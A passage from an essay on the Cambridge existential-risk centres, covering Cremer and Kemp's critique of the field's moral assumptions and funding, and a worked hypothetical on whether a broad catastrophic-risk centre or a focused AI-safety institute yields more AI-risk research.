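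The ideas also affect what counts as a disaster. Under Bostrom's definition, humanity suffers an existential catastrophe if it permanently fails to reach "technological maturity", roughly the greatest control over nature that is physically feasible. The definition covers a nuclear war that kills everyone, but also a billion years of fair and sustainable life on Earth without much new technology, though many people would consider that a triumph.

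Cremer and Kemp argued that very few people hold this combination of views. In one survey, less than a quarter of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, 90% of the 760 respondents were men. Cremer and Kemp conceded that an unpopular view may still be correct, but argued that scholars who claim to speak for humanity should not rely on a single unusual morality, especially when a handful of very rich donors pay for the work. They named Tallinn and Musk among the donors and noted that Musk sat on CSER's advisory board.

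Cremer and Kemp also feared that the field could make the world more dangerous. Officials who believe everything is at stake may take measures they would never otherwise consider. A prestigious affiliation increases this risk because it makes officials more likely to listen. Cremer and Kemp wanted researchers to study how extinction might happen separately from theories about what would make the future good, and to let the public deliberate about which risks to accept.

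Their critique is much stronger against the grand calculations than against worry about AI. People can care whether eight billion living people die without believing in simulated minds, and when Gowers repeated Tsimerman's figure of eight million lives saved, he was counting only people alive today. Ordinary morality justifies research on loss of control, but not giving extinction overwhelming priority over a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity. Without that priority, the case for a centre that studies only AI is weaker.

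Cremer and Kemp report that by December 2021 Open Philanthropy had given $196 million for work on potential risks from AI, not all of it about extinction, and $37 million for projects on global catastrophic risks. Researchers on AI risk were by then much less short of money than in 2012, so each CSER post that went to another subject was a smaller loss to AI research than it would have been earlier.

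On the other hand, CSER's wider range of subjects had done little to change the field's basic ideas. Shahar Avin and others at the centre proposed classifying dangers by the vital system they threaten, the way the harm spreads and the reason prevention fails. This scheme can group a volcano with a computer virus, and it requires no view about the distant future. But Cremer and Kemp found that few scholars had adopted such alternatives. In May 2021 one alternative, from another group, had 24 citations, compared with 1,046 for Bostrom's two main papers on existential risk.

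Cremer and Kemp (2024) republished the critique in a book on existential risk that also contains a chapter co-written by Rees and Ó hÉigeartaigh. Critics and founders should appear side by side like this in an academic subject. The centre's breadth helped here, because an institute that donors had set up to work only on AI might well not have employed Kemp.

### A hypothetical break-even calculation

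To use invented numbers, suppose a broad centre spends 30 of its 100 units of money on AI risk, and that if it did not exist, a focused rival would get the same 100 units and spend them all on AI risk. The broad centre does 70 units less of this work itself, so for someone who cares only about AI risk, it is the better choice only if the legitimacy it creates leads other people to do more than 70 extra units of AI-risk work elsewhere.

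Now suppose a focused rival could have raised only 40 units, because the other 60 came from donors who would never have funded an institute on superintelligence. The broad centre spends 30 units on AI risk, so its legitimacy has to add only a little over 10 for it to come out ahead. If the rival could have raised just 20, the broad centre comes out ahead without any benefit from legitimacy.

In general, the extra AI-risk work must exceed *F* − *A* − *v* × *N*. Here *F* is the money the focused rival would have had, *A* is the broad centre's spending on AI risk, *N* is its spending on everything else, and *v* is the value of a pound of that other spending relative to a pound spent on AI risk. The calculation above set *v* at zero, as a donor interested only in AI would. Someone who thinks a pound spent on preventing a pandemic is half as valuable as a pound spent on AI risk would set it at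 0.5.

The answer also depends on how much of the new work is about AI. If the centre lends prestige to the study of catastrophic risk in general, only some of the people it inspires will study AI. In the table, that share is one quarter, roughly the proportion of AI papers that Jehn and colleagues found in the existential-risk literature.

| Assumptions | New work needed if the rival would have had 100 units | New work needed if the rival would have had 40 units |
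|---|---|---|
| Other work has no value; all new work is on AI risk | More than 70 | More than 10 |
| Other work has half the value; all new work is on AI risk | More than 35 | None |
| Other work has no value; a quarter of new work is on AI risk | More than 280 | More than 40 |
| Other work has half the value; a quarter of new work is on AI risk | More than 56 | None |

If none of the new work is on AI and the other work has no value, no amount of prestige will be enough in either column. The two "None" entries slightly overstate the case for the broad centre, because they assume that the remaining 60 units would otherwise have done no good. If those units had gone to other work on catastrophes at half the value, they would have been worth 30, bringing the alternative's total to 70. The broad centre's own work is worth 65, so its legitimacy would still have to add more than 5.

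The real Cambridge centres were probably closer to the right-hand column. Tallinn's seed money and the Future of Life Institute's grant for a director could certainly have gone to a focused rival. But Leverhulme's £10 million, the Templeton grants and Feinberg's endowment were much larger in total, and most of that money would probably have gone to other academic subjects otherwise. Many of the staff would probably also have worked on other subjects, since experts on volcanoes or infectious disease were unlikely to become AI-safety engineers.

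The founders, Price, Tallinn and Ó hÉigeartaigh, were all deeply interested in AI, and a focused institute might have had the time they spent on climate workshops. If CSER's presence discouraged someone from proposing a Cambridge centre on AI safety alone, a focused institute also lost the chance of a home at Cambridge, as well as money.

The third row of the table is the least favourable to Tallinn, and Cambridge's recent choices make it more relevant. If the new chair and degrees in "global risk" mainly produce experts on pandemics and climate, even a large gain in legitimacy may add little to the work Tallinn wanted. Rees, who had warned about engineered viruses before he said much about AI, would have good reason to welcome that result.
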